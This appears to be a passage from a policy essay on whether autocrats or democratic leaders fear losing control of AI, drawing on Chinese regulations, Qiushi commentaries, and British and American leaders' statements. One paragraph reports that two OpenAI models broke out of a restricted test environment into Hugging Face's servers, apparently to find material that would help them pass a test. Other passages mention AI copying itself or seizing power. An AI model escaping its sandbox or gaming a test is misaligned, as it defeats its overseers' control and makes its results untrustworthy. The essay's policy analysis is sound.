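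This argument dates from 2022 and concerns systems that find patterns in data. A ruler can also use today's models to analyze foreign research and generate objections to a policy. But he has to want these objections, and his officials have to give him a model that isn't restricted from producing them.

Official publications in China also discuss loss of control of AI openly, so Chinese leaders can easily learn that the danger exists. They are more likely to miss a fault in a particular system, especially if the ruler has praised the system or the official responsible would lose his job over the fault.

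#### How a harsh fate can make a ruler less informed

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper on how autocrats come to make disastrous decisions, gives a reason why fear might make such decisions more likely. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he is ousted later. He then values loyalty more than competence in the people around him.

Suppose an AI system has a serious fault. A competent adviser has a 10 per cent chance of missing it and a 10 per cent chance of betraying the ruler. A loyal but less able adviser has a 40 per cent chance of missing it and a 1 per cent chance of betrayal. Missing the fault is a loss of 0.5 for the ruler. Betrayal is a loss of 5 for an autocrat and 1.2 for a democratic leader, the same as losing office in the earlier model. The autocrat's expected loss is 0.55 with the competent adviser and 0.25 with the loyal one,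 so he chooses the loyal one. The democratic leader chooses the competent adviser, with an expected loss of 0.17 instead of 0.21.

The autocrat would choose differently if he knew that the fault could bring him down as surely as a betrayal. He would then also lose 5 if the fault went unnoticed, and the competent adviser would be the safer choice by 1.0 to 2.05. But he would have to understand the danger of AI before choosing the advisers who were supposed to explain it to him.

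A serious problem for the argument from personal exposure is that the fear it relies on may lead autocrats to choose advisers who miss the danger.

### Whether suspicion makes up for bad information

Autocrats may be careful even without good information, because a ruler who expects plots distrusts anything powerful that he doesn't control. Beraja and colleagues mention that China detained Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, for months after he angered the Communist Party. Ma had criticised financial regulators, which is far less threatening than plotting a coup.

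A suspicious ruler can correct for dishonest reports. In the earlier model, an AI system that protects the ruler is worth deploying only if the chance of losing control is below 5.3 per cent. Suppose the true chance is 8 per cent but officials say it is 2 per cent. A ruler who believes them will deploy the system, while one who assumes they understate every risk fourfold will refuse it.

But an autocrat who distrusts his generals may trust a machine more, as in Harari's story of the security algorithm. He may also think he commands an AI system because he appointed the company's head and his own staff hold the passwords. These precautions could stop a disloyal general from taking over the system, but they wouldn't help if the system itself stopped following instructions. He might even reject a reliable foreign system and trust a less reliable one built at home.

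### Chinese rules and warnings

China's rules on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to subvert state power. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The rules don't cover systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. The exemption makes sense if the main concern is what citizens read, but a dangerous system could escape from a laboratory before it had any users.

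The timing of these rules also counts against Max Tegmark's suggestion that Elon Musk's warning led to China's first AI regulations. China published a draft in April 2023, before Musk visited Beijing at the end of May. China's rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since 2022.

Chinese guidance deals with loss of control more directly. In 2024, a national standards committee published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take power from humans among future risks. Beijing has since released a framework warning that AI's development may accelerate itself, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that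 researchers at the American company Anthropic describe.

Xi has called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to Wang's *Accurately Grasping the Development Logic and Governance Path of AI* (2026). Xi did not specify who should control it. For the leader of a communist party, "controllable" may mean controllable by the Party as much as by humans in general.

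In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a restricted test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test. *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, used the incident to argue that loss of control is a real risk. Zhong blamed American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety and said AI must always remain under human control. But Zhong also rejected giving up AI and criticised the European Union for regulating it too strictly.

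*Qiushi* itself published a stronger warning on 16 November. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid improvement in AI, these models might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), an extract on the journal's website, repeated the warning eleven days later.

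The warning is only a small part of the essay. It follows passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict. Qing argues that no country can manage such risks alone, calls for international cooperation, and criticises countries that impose export controls or form exclusive groups. The essay does not discuss the danger to the Party's rule.

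*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may see it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Chinese companies are not slowing down. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If China's leaders were very afraid of AI that improves itself, they could presumably stop a Chinese company from announcing such a goal.

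### British and American statements

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" aims for people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, for developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, for independent experts to check developers' work, and for the public to be confident that AI does good. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

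How Burnham learned of the danger is as relevant as the proposal. The government's AI Security Institute had advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter. An autocrat could create a similar institute, but its experts would need to believe they could safely give him bad news.

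A British prime minister who loses office can usually expect a quiet retirement, so a leader can evidently worry about losing control of AI without fearing prison or death. Burnham may also give up less by being cautious than an American or Chinese leader would, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

Donald Trump has been less consistent. On 26 September 2026, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China, and compared fears about AI to other supposed hoaxes, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). jacquesthibs reports that on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

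Trump's prospects after leaving office can't have changed much in those eight weeks, so they probably don't explain the change in tone. Burnham's position in November and Trump's in September also differed more from each other than either did from the official Chinese position, so whether a leader was elected doesn't easily explain the differences.

### Whether any of it reveals personal fear

A leader's fear for himself should lead to different policies from a wish to censor, compete with other states or prevent a global catastrophe:

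| Motive | Likely policy or statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling information | Limits on what AI can tell the public | China's 2023 rules on generative AI |
| Competing with other states | Criticism of rivals or a refusal to slow down | Zhong's commentary; Trump's remarks in September |
| Preventing a general catastrophe | Warnings about humanity and calls for international rules | Qing's essay; Burnham's proposed compact |
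| A leader's own safety | Limits on AI in his guard, his communications and the command of his army | Possibly the agreement on military decisions |

The agreement on military decisions is the only example that might reflect personal fear. Xi has an obvious interest in preventing any machine, or anyone who controls one, from giving orders to his army. But even a leader in no personal danger has good reasons to want humans involved, such as avoiding an accidental war. Trump also accepted the principle, so the agreement doesn't show that autocrats are more cautious.

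Leaders' public silence about the danger AI poses to them personally is weak evidence that they don't worry about it. An autocrat who announced that AI could help someone overthrow him would give his enemies the idea and admit that he was vulnerable. We would learn more from knowing which AI systems Xi lets his bodyguards use than from anything in the Party journal *Qiushi*, but that information is secret.
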